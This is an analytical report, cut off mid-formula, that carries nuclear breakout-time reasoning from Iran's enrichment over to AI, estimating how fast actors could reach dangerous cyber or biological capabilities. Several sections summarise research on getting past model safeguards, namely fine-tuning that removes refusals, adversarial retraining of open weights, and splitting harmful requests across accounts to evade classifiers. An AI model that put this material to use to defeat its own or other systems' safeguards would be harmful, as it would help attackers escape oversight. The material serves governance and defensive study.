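# Breakout time for switching AI research capacity to dangerous capability development

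## What is breakout time, and how does it apply to AI?

Breakout time is the time an actor would need to turn the resources it already has into a specified dangerous capability, counted from the day it decides to do so. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where the resources are uranium and the machines that enrich it, and the capability is usually enough material for one bomb. In AI, the resources are chips, trained models, researchers and data, and the capability might be a model that can run a large cyberattack or help someone make a pathogen. In both fields, breakout time is a hypothetical figure for what an actor could do if it chose to, and is mainly useful to whoever would have to notice and stop the attempt.

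Analysts have publicly calculated Iran's breakout time from published inspection data for more than a decade, and have argued about the results. Few estimates have been published for AI, so the nuclear case is a better place to learn how breakout time behaves.

### The enrichment sum

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Bomb-makers want roughly 90% uranium-235. They enrich the uranium by passing it as a gas through a series of linked centrifuges, which spin it so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), which reflect both how much uranium is processed and how far the uranium-235 concentration rises.

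The end point has an official size. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, works with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material with which nobody can rule out a bomb. For highly enriched uranium the IAEA sets this at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90%. (The 25 kilograms refer to the isotope alone and not to the whole mass of metal, a point on which some accounts slip.)

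In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated that making that much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. The textbook formula gives a similar figure. It assigns a kilogram of uranium with a share x of uranium-235 a value V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)), and the separative work is the total value of the product and waste minus that of the feed. If the waste still holds 0.3 to 0.4% uranium-235, a kilogram of 90% uranium takes 170 to 193 SWU, and a bomb's worth takes roughly 4,700 to 5,400.

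Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, delivered 0.75 to 1 SWU a year on Heinonen's figures, and the nuclear deal that Iran made with six powers in 2015 left it 5,060 of them for enrichment. Hence:

5,000 SWU ÷ (5,060 machines × 1 SWU a year) ≈ 1 year

At 0.75 SWU per machine the answer is nearer sixteen months.

A stock of partly enriched uranium shortens breakout time a great deal, because most of the work is removing uranium-238 while there is still a lot of it. A plant has to process almost 290 kilograms of natural uranium to make one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium. It needs about 29 kilograms if it starts from 3.5% enriched uranium, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, and fewer than five if it starts from 20%.

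Several published figures can be used to estimate these times. Heinonen estimated that 9,000 IR-1s would need three months starting from 3.5% material, which implies about 2,250 SWU. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*, by Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson of the Arms Control Association (2020), says that a country that has enriched uranium to 20% has completed about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. The IAEA counted 440.9 kilograms of 60% uranium in Iran's stockpile in June 2025. *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, by the Princeton physicist Goldston (2026), calculates that enriching all of it to 90% would take only 564 SWU. This would produce enough material for nine weapons, at about 63 SWU each.

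| Starting material | Work left for one bomb's worth | Time for 5,060 IR-1s at 1 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | about 5,000 SWU | about 12 months |
| Reactor-grade (3.5%) | about 2,250 SWU | about 5 months |
| 20% | about 500 SWU | about 5 weeks |
| 60% | about 63 SWU | 4 to 5 days |

These times are bare arithmetic. They assume that the stock is large enough, and apart from whatever allowance Heinonen built into his three months they leave out the time it takes to rearrange the machines. (The ideal formula gives 1,500 to 2,000 SWU for the 3.5% row, so he probably did build one in.)

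The one-year figure for the 2015 deal needs the same check, because the deal also let Iran keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to at most 3.67%. That stock holds about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, well short of what a bomb needs, but using it first would save 800 to 950 SWU. Breakout would then take nine or ten months if each IR-1 delivers a full SWU a year, or twelve to fourteen months if each delivers 0.75. One year is therefore a fair central estimate, not a worst case. Before the terms were final, Heinonen assumed 6,500 centrifuges and a slightly larger stock and got seven to eight months. He remarked that one would need to know what parameters Washington had used.

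### Breakout, sneak-out and latency

In the narrow sense, a breakout is an open dash in which the state uses plants that inspectors know about and accepts that they will see it or that it will have to expel them. In a sneak-out, the state works in secret. It might build an entire hidden chain from mine to centrifuge, or it might make low-enriched gas at a declared plant and finish enriching it at a small undeclared one. Heinonen adds "creep-out", in which a state lets its permitted stock grow in steps that each look too small to fight over. He regards sneak-out as the hardest of these to detect, and cites the Soviet centrifuge programme, which ran for years without Western intelligence finding it, and North Korea's centrifuge plant, which also came as a surprise.

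Latency is the ability to build something that one has not built. The US intelligence community concluded in 2007 that Iran had the technical competence to build a bomb but had not decided to make one, and its director repeated that judgement in 2016. Breakout time measures only latency, not intent. Between mid-2019 and mid-2020, Iran's breakout time fell from about a year to three to six months, but the Arms Control Association notes that the State Department still saw no decision to build a weapon.

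The usual breakout estimate also stops short of a finished weapon. *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a critique from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, of how the then secretary of state had presented the talks, argues that one bomb's worth of uranium would achieve little. Iran could not put a warhead on a missile without first testing the design, and the test would use up the material. A threat assessment for Israel's defence minister, leaked in June 2020, gave two breakout times for Iran that differed only in their endpoint: six months to enough material for a weapon, and about two years to a bomb.

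### The number against the response

A breakout time of one year is long enough only if it exceeds the response time, which is the time others need to detect the attempt, agree on what to do and do it.

The IAEA plans its inspections on this basis. For each kind of material, it estimates a "conversion time", the time needed to turn the material into finished metal bomb parts. This is seven to ten days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for its oxide, and three to twelve months for uranium enriched to below 20%. The IAEA deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, namely that the state already has every facility it needs, has rehearsed the process and has the rest of the bomb ready. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion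 time. If inspectors visited a store of highly enriched metal only once a year, they could arrive fifty weeks after the metal had been made into bomb parts.

In the Iran talks, American negotiators worked backwards from a target breakout time. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), they were instructed to lengthen Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. Iran then had about 19,000 centrifuges, and its breakout time before the talks had been two to three months. Because breakout time depends on both centrifuges and the stockpile of enriched uranium, the deal had to limit both, as the physicist David Albright (2014) had told the US Senate.

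Heinonen estimated that if Iran cheated openly, inspectors would know within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act formally. If Iran concealed its work, the evidence would come from environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyse, and a second round to confirm the finding would add at least another month. By his count, that would leave governments three or four months to act, so detection would use up nearly half of the six or seven months in total. That total is close to the seven or eight months of breakout time he expected under the deal, but well short of Washington's figure of a year.

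The deal held for about three years. The United States withdrew in 2018, and from May 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits in announced steps. In February 2020, *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2020) put breakout time at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. Iran would soon have enough low-enriched uranium to skip one of the four enrichment steps, so a modest addition to its stock would suddenly shorten breakout time. Breakout time shrank further as Iran installed more powerful centrifuges, and Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* later put Iran perhaps a week away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for five bombs.

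Israel and the United States bombed the programme in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in late February 2026. The first campaign destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, which Iran had only just declared. The IAEA said it did not know exactly where that plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since the campaign. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) describes the 2015 agreement as now defunct. As of mid-November the agency could not verify the state or location of the 440.9 kilograms, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war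 deadlocked* (2026).

Any estimate of Iran's breakout time in late 2026 is thus close to a guess. The calculation is still simple, but nobody outside Iran knows the inputs. If Iran has the stock of 60% enriched uranium and one hidden cascade of 175 modern centrifuges, which Goldston thinks credible, it could make enough enriched uranium for a bomb every 25 days. If it has no working cascade, the time is much longer.

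### A definition for AI

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. They measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, named after a common Nvidia data-centre chip. Training produces weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run or change the model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower task, using a small fraction of the original compute. Inference is running the model.

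Breakout time for AI can be calculated in the same way as for uranium, with FLOP in place of separative work and chips in place of centrifuges. Suppose a capability required a training run of 10^26 FLOP. An H100 manages at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number formats common in training, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of that. The run would then take about 29 days on 100,000 H100s, or nine to ten months on 10,000. The weights of a capable model are like partly enriched uranium because much of the work has already been done, and an actor that starts with them may only need to fine-tune.

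The 10^26 is a round number for illustration; nobody has shown that any particular dangerous capability sits there. The sum also leaves out preparing data, failed experiments and testing. Still, it makes clear that "the breakout time for AI is six months" means nothing as it stands. A usable statement has to fix five things:

- The actor. Who is switching, and under what constraints of law, money and skill?
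- The starting resources. These include chips, weights, staff and data, and also whatever work the rules already let the actor do.
- The end point, meaning the capability at which the clock stops and some test of whether the actor has it. Developers' own capability thresholds are one source of candidates.
- Openness or secrecy. A project that must hide will probably move more slowly, but others will also start to respond later.
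- The starting date. Methods improve and chip stocks grow, so an actor that needs a year today may need less next spring without having broken any rule.

A well-formed claim might be that a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents and the weights of its own best model, working openly from 1 January 2027, would need X months to have a model that passes test Y.

Four actors cover most of the cases people worry about. A leading AI company has the chips, staff and best weights in one place, so switching may take only a decision by its managers. A state leaving an agreement, like Iran in an open breakout, can requisition chips and researchers from its own companies, in view of the other parties. A covert project is the counterpart of sneak-out. It is hidden from those entitled to inspect it and has to find chips, power and people without drawing attention. The holder of open or stolen weights has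 no close counterpart in the Iranian case. It may be a small group with few chips, but it starts with a model that someone else has already trained. Barnett and Scher (2025) observe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that if fine-tuning alone could make a model dangerous, the amount of compute regulators need to worry about is low. They also judged, in May 2025, that AI developers' security fell far short of what would keep a determined state from stealing weights.

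Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher wrote that research agenda, a catalogue of about 400 questions, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI holds that AI development on its present course will probably end in human extinction, and it wants governments to build the means to halt that development. Some actors might cheat on a halt, so the agenda includes questions about "compute breakout time", which Barnett and Scher define as how long an actor would take "to do particular prohibited AI activities". They ask about two such activities.

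One activity is making chips in secret. The question is how long China or North Korea would need to produce an H100-class chip, given different realistic states of their supply chains. The answer depends heavily on details such as whether using older chip factories would reduce performance 1.3-fold or fivefold. The other activity is building covert data centres. How long this would take depends on how much capacity a state already has and what controls are built into the chips. Barnett and Scher think this question matters especially in a world where rivals hold each other back by threatening sabotage, because such threats work only against projects that the other side can see. Elsewhere in the agenda, they add a third question, which is how long an actor would take to reach a given level of model capability.

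They put no figures on any of these. Their definition also differs slightly from the one above because it measures the time an activity takes, whereas danger comes from a capability. An actor that starts with nothing needs chips, then a data centre, then a training run, so the times partly add up. For an actor that already has 100,000 chips and a good model, the first two stages take no time, and only the last question matters. That question has become more pressing since writers on AI policy began to propose basing the terms of a pause on a target breakout time, much as the Iran deal did.

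### Where the analogy fails

AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity". The IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms is a cautious convention, but it gives every analyst of Iran's programme the same starting point. No body has the standing to declare that a given number of FLOP, or a given test score, amounts to one dangerous capability. Barnett and Scher list more basic questions as open, namely whether the rules should aim at harms on the scale of extinction or of millions of deaths, and whether they should control only large training runs or also fine-tuning and inference. Even for Iran, where the physics is settled, measuring the time to a "bomb" rather than to "material" could turn six months into two years, so estimates for AI are likely to vary more.

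The amount of work required can also change in AI. Enriching enough uranium to 90% for a bomb takes about 5,000 SWU whatever the technology, and better centrifuges only do it faster. In AI, better methods reduce the number of FLOP that a given capability requires. Barnett and Scher warn that this may make controlling compute less effective over time, and that governments may have to monitor ever smaller clusters. A state's breakout time could fall because of research published abroad, even if the state froze its chip stock and complied with every limit.

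The nuclear analogy is a decent guide to AI chips but a poor one to models, because weights can be copied, which undermines much of what nuclear inspectors rely on. If a state diverts uranium, its records no longer match the measured stock, which gives inspectors a chance of catching it. Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged. In March 2026, Iran's foreign minister offered to dilute the country's stock of 60% enriched uranium, and doing so under inspection would have lengthened breakout time by a known amount. Deleting a model gives no such assurance unless one can show that no other copy exists, which is impossible in practice for an openly released model. Barnett and Scher consider chips a convenient point of control because large numbers of them are detectable, they are easy to count, and their supply chain is concentrated. In these respects, chips are rather like centrifuges.

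AI can also speed up its own development, because a model that writes code and runs experiments can help build its successor. Enriched uranium does not speed up further enrichment. A state that has enriched uranium to 20% has already done 90% of the work, but a known formula shows how much remains. Nobody has an equivalent curve for AI, so an actor that seems to be halfway to the end point might be much closer in time than that. How much closer depends on how useful its current models are to its own researchers.

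The last difference is that nobody enriches uranium to 90% by accident, whereas an AI developer can train a general-purpose model for ordinary commercial reasons and learn only afterwards, from testing, that it has a dangerous capability. Breakout time as defined here does not apply in that case, because there was no decision to start counting from.

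## Which capabilities count as the end point?

Breakout time depends on which capability counts as the end point, even when the actor, the chips and the date are the same. By OpenAI's own assessment of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, the company's breakout time in September 2026 was zero for autonomous attacks on well-defended computer systems, because Astra could already carry them out. It was also treated as zero, as a precaution, for helping a novice make a known biological weapon. For inventing a new pathogen or automating OpenAI's own research, it was positive but unknown.

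Developers' published safety policies are the closest thing AI has to an agreed list of end points. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which set capability thresholds. They most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Developers wrote their thresholds to decide when a model needs more protection, so they have reason to set them early. Treaty proposals instead use superintelligence as an end point.

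### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI and Anthropic each set one threshold for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in making a known threat. Similarly, a model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it gives significant help to someone with a basic technical background. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole engineering cycle on connected equipment without a human.

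Anthropic has changed the wording of CB-2, its threshold for new weapons. In the version that METR reproduces, a model met the threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme with expert teams. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, describes the newer test, which is whether the model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it may change which models meet the threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic thought that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet it placed the model below CB-2 and called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Under the older wording, Mythos 5 might well have met the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026),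 published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for both new weapons and automated AI research, so a breakout estimate has to name the version it uses.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and judged that it reaches CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic (2026) assigned it CB-1 because it is about as capable as earlier models that the company had placed at that level as a precaution. As evidence that it falls short of CB-2, Anthropic cites experts who probed the model and found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made errors that users from outside the field missed. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the same verdict on the slightly earlier Mythos 5.1 and notes that the verdict depended heavily on labour-intensive human evaluations. In October, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude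 Haiku 5.5, a small model, using only automated tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts Astra at High and not at Critical, on these results:

| Test | Astra's score | OpenAI's indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *For High* | | |
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% (63.1% if refusals count as correct) | 31% |
| Fixing published lab protocols | 41.4% (45.4%) | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% (90.0%) | 80% |
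| Fixing unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% (63.5%) | 36.4% |
| *For Critical* | | |
| Predicting which viral shells assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting the effect of protein mutations | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which cells a coronavirus enters | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting how viruses of bacteria evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra passes the tacit-knowledge test only if its refusals count as right answers. Counting them that way is a sensible guard against underestimating a model, but it makes the result an upper bound. The thresholds for Critical are even less firm. OpenAI calls three of them difficult to set and consulted 14 outside experts on them. None of the four tasks involves designing a weapon.

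*AI #195*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that both companies have since released newer models, GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. The September verdicts do not automatically apply to these models. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that testers asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and to plan how to check the results. This test is directly relevant to the part of OpenAI's Critical definition about working without a human.

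### Offensive cyber capability

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. On 1 September it made the designation, its first at that level, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model qualifies in either of two ways. It can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them with no human involved, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. ("Hardened" systems are ones whose makers have added layers of defence. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to do something its user should not be able to do.)

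The strongest evidence comes from trials in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. It broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build lacked some of the official release's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. It took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

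Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, got weaker results. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Both sets of results could be right, because the tests may have used different targets, budgets and definitions of "hardened". But OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" systems, and the company has described two such trials in detail. An analyst who wanted to see more successes could reasonably conclude from the same evidence that Astra has not reached the end point and that the breakout time is therefore above zero.

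Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, as its strongest releases in cyber at the time. Its summary of risk findings for Opus 5.5 covers weapons, AI research and misalignment but gives no separate verdict on cyberattacks. Readers therefore can't tell from these statements whether a Claude model would meet OpenAI's definition of Critical.

### Automated AI research

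Automated AI research does no damage by itself, but it matters as an end point because it could speed up work on the other dangerous capabilities, possibly by a lot. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI set the High threshold at roughly the effect of giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical threshold was full automation. One sign of it would be models improving by a generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

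Anthropic sets its threshold at a model that could replace large groups of leading scientists, or make them far faster, in fields where rapid progress carries serious risks. It checks whether a model could replace its research staff and whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. A sustained doubling can be confirmed only after the fact, so a company that relied on it alone would learn some months late that it had passed the end point.

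Both companies place their September models below these thresholds. On a set of engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score 85%. Astra found the cause of 78% of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, which is below the company's threshold for High. Neither score can be converted into an estimate of the time remaining, because the last problems on such a test may be much harder than the first, and actual research also involves choosing what to work on. How much today's partial automation already speeds up research is a separate question, and measurements of it differ.

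### Superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The draft treaty, also from MIRI, is meant to stop development well before that point, before anyone builds a system able to automate AI research, because Scher and colleagues think such a system could lead to superintelligence within months or a few years.

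Superintelligence is close to unusable as the end point for a breakout clock, because nobody has a test for it and no developer publishes a finding on how near its models are. The definition covers every cognitive task, so a system could be far beyond humans at most of them and still fall short. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, which is why the treaty limits computation and research instead of relying on measurements of those capabilities. For anyone worried about superintelligence, the practical end point is therefore automated AI research. The draft cites independent experts whose median dates for it range from 2028 to 2033.

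### When the model already exists

Once a developer has a model above a threshold, that developer's breakout time is zero. For everyone else, breakout time is the time it takes to get access to the model and past its safeguards, since no further research or training is needed.

Astra illustrates this delay. OpenAI first opened Astra's advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders planned for later. For other users, the model refuses many requests, separate classifiers screen what gets through, and OpenAI can restrict suspicious accounts. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can try more than once, and OpenAI expects some to split a harmful project into innocent-looking steps across several accounts. They could also steal the weights or wait for someone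 to release a comparable model openly.

These delays vary by actor much more than the length of a training run does. A government with legal power over the company might need only an order, while a criminal group might need a stolen login or might never get in. The same holds in biology. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked scientists whose work with Claude could have supported weapons development. Anthropic had to notice them first, so this barrier depends on detection as much as on refusals.

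### From a capable model to actual harm

There is a gap between a model being able to answer questions about viruses and a person being able to grow one. The best evidence on the size of that gap comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and the language models available at the time, and the rest could use only the internet.

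The models made no clear difference. In the group that had them, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others (about four people and five people). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with the models slightly reducing the chance of success, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

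The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models should remove some of it, and Astra now beats most experts on several written troubleshooting tests. Better models should help less if the participants' main problem was poor manual skill. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models that would settle this. The original trial also didn't include trained biologists, who need a different kind of help.

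Most estimates for Iran stop the clock when it has enough enriched uranium for a weapon. This works reasonably well because the uranium is usually the hardest part to obtain, inspectors can measure it, and the remaining work is easier to hide. For cyberattacks, it makes similar sense to stop the clock once the model is capable enough. Astra went from a one-line goal to a working browser exploit in under two days. An attacker would still have to deliver the exploit and avoid notice, and Astra scored only 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, compared with 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. But delivery and evasion are also software work, and models are getting better at them.

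The convention transfers badly to biology, because a model is not the material of a weapon, and someone who has one still needs organisms, equipment and practice. Using a CB-1 model as the end point gives a very short breakout time, with almost no information about when an attack could happen. That end point is still defensible for deciding when to add safeguards, since a company can control its model but not other people's laboratories. A government preparing for an attack needs an estimate that also includes the time an attacker would spend on the remaining steps.

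### Hard cases

A company banned from developing cyber weapons might keep improving its coding models, and coding ability is hard to separate from cyber capability. OpenAI reported Astra's gains in the two together. After Astra had broken into the browser and the operating system, it wrote patches for the flaws it had used. Finding a flaw to fix it and finding one to exploit it are the same work until near the end. If the end point were a set score on an exploitation test, inspectors could at least tell whether a model had reached it, whatever its makers intended. There would still be no decision from which to start timing, so the best option is probably to count the permitted coding model among the company's starting resources and time only the remaining steps.

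Safety research raises the same problem. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's better behaviour to more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Better grading should also make a model more capable. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, and it is arguable whether that includes a paper about grading. Regulators will ban a good deal of useful safety work if they judge research by its effect, but a company could relabel its capability research if they judge by purpose.

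Testing for dangerous capabilities can shorten breakout time. OpenAI tested what Astra could do in biology using "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse requests, and gave one to SecureBio for independent tests. Anyone with such a version is not delayed by the model's own safeguards. Banning these versions would lengthen breakout time by the time it takes to train one, but testers would have trouble telling whether a model lacks a capability or is refusing to use it.

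## How quickly can an existing model be adapted to a dangerous task?

The fastest way to develop a dangerous capability is to adapt an existing model. An actor that holds the weights can change the model's objective, fine-tune it, or give it new tools and reference material. None of these requires a new frontier training run. The computing may take from a few hours on a couple of chips to a few months on a thousand chips for an ambitious project. Most of the remaining delay comes from assembling people and data, and from laboratory work.

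Most of the effort in building a model goes into general skills, so adapting an existing one takes relatively little. In its original training, a model learns language, scientific facts, programming and some ability to reason, and a harmful project draws on nearly all of these. The model may lack some specialist knowledge, which further training can supply. Or it may have all the knowledge it needs but refuse to help because its developer trained it to, and those refusals are easy to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reviews earlier attempts to make open models resist harmful retraining and concludes that attackers can consistently defeat these protections within several hundred training steps, each of which is one small adjustment of the weights.

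### Reversing an objective

The best-known early demonstration came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company that had been invited to speak at a Swiss arms-control conference about how AI for drug discovery could be misused. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company took software that normally penalised toxicity and made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours of computing, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that the company's models predicted to be even more toxic.

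The toxicity of the 40,000 molecules is only a prediction, because the company made none of them. It also did not check whether anyone could make them. King's College London therefore overstates the result when it calls them highly toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, correctly says that the company showed how easily someone can redirect such a system but did not prove that the particular structures are toxic.

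The six hours cover only one stage, from changing the objective to having a list of candidates. The company already had a molecule generator and a toxicity predictor, built for medical purposes, which a newcomer would first need to build or obtain. The figure also excludes the time needed to choose a candidate, make it and test whether it works. An attacker could skip some of this work by picking a known agent from the list, but known agents are already in the literature, so the software would have contributed little. Its distinctive contribution is new structures, and the lack of testing matters most for these because their toxicity has only been predicted.

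Reversing the objective worked quickly because the software already scored toxicity as a separate quantity. A general language model has no comparable score to reverse, so redirecting one usually takes further training, or at least a way to bypass its refusals.

### Further training by a well-equipped attacker

OpenAI acted as an attacker against its own model before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with skilled staff, good training systems, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker cannot train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

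That budget gives a rough idea of the time involved. If an hour on an H100 costs $4, a million dollars buys 250,000 hours, or about ten days on 1,000 chips. Nine million dollars would keep the same chips busy for three months, or 10,000 chips for nine days. For comparison, the earlier illustrative run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $280 million at the same price. (The seven figures describe the imagined attacker's means and are not OpenAI's own bill.)

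Wallace and colleagues first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. They then used further training and tools to try to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cyberattacks.

In biology, the model improved substantially on many tests. It was compared with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold. On OpenAI's own tests, the adapted model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a rival open model, with web access. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Most of the improvement came from ending the model's refusals and giving it a web browser, so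 the attackers mainly released ability that it already had.

The extra training achieved almost nothing in cyber. The model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Both it and o3 failed every exercise in simulated computer networks unless they received hints. Wallace and colleagues blamed most of the failures on general weaknesses: the model managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three quarters of them. A well-resourced attacker could perhaps make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably expose the attacker.

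OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the adapted model did not reach High in either field.

This result concerns whether retraining can reach the dangerous level at all, and it includes no measured time. If OpenAI was right, an attacker with these means could not have reached High by retraining gpt-oss in August 2025, however long it repeated the same methods. The cyber result also suggests that a better general model would have helped. Thirteen months later, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, the level above High, while hacking practice had not brought gpt-oss to either level. Astra's weights are not public, so the quickest plan for a group that depends on open weights may be to wait for a stronger release. The length of that wait depends on how far open models trail closed ones.

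The study leaves out most of the work that comes before training. OpenAI already had the staff and systems on the first day, and Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their datasets took more expertise than a novice would have. The study also leaves out physical work. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for steps that an attacker might find difficult.

OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near its level. The rival models did not get the same hostile retraining, so their worst-case abilities are probably higher than their scores, and the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, none of them a clear jump, could still carry open models to High or Critical. Each release might then slightly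 shorten an outsider's breakout time, and no single developer would see itself as responsible for the total.

### Restoring knowledge that a developer has removed

If hostile retraining mostly releases knowledge a model already has, a developer could try to keep that knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed documents containing biology that someone could misuse. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the cost of training and did not make the models noticeably worse at other subjects.

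O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models were still resisting when the test ended after 10,000 steps, which is more than ten times as much hostile training as the best earlier safeguards withstood. Those safeguards, which developers add after the main training, also failed when the models were retrained on harmless text, so a company could remove one by accident while adapting an open model to its own business. Harmless retraining did not restore any of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

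The result can also be read as a price. The usual approximation for training compute is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

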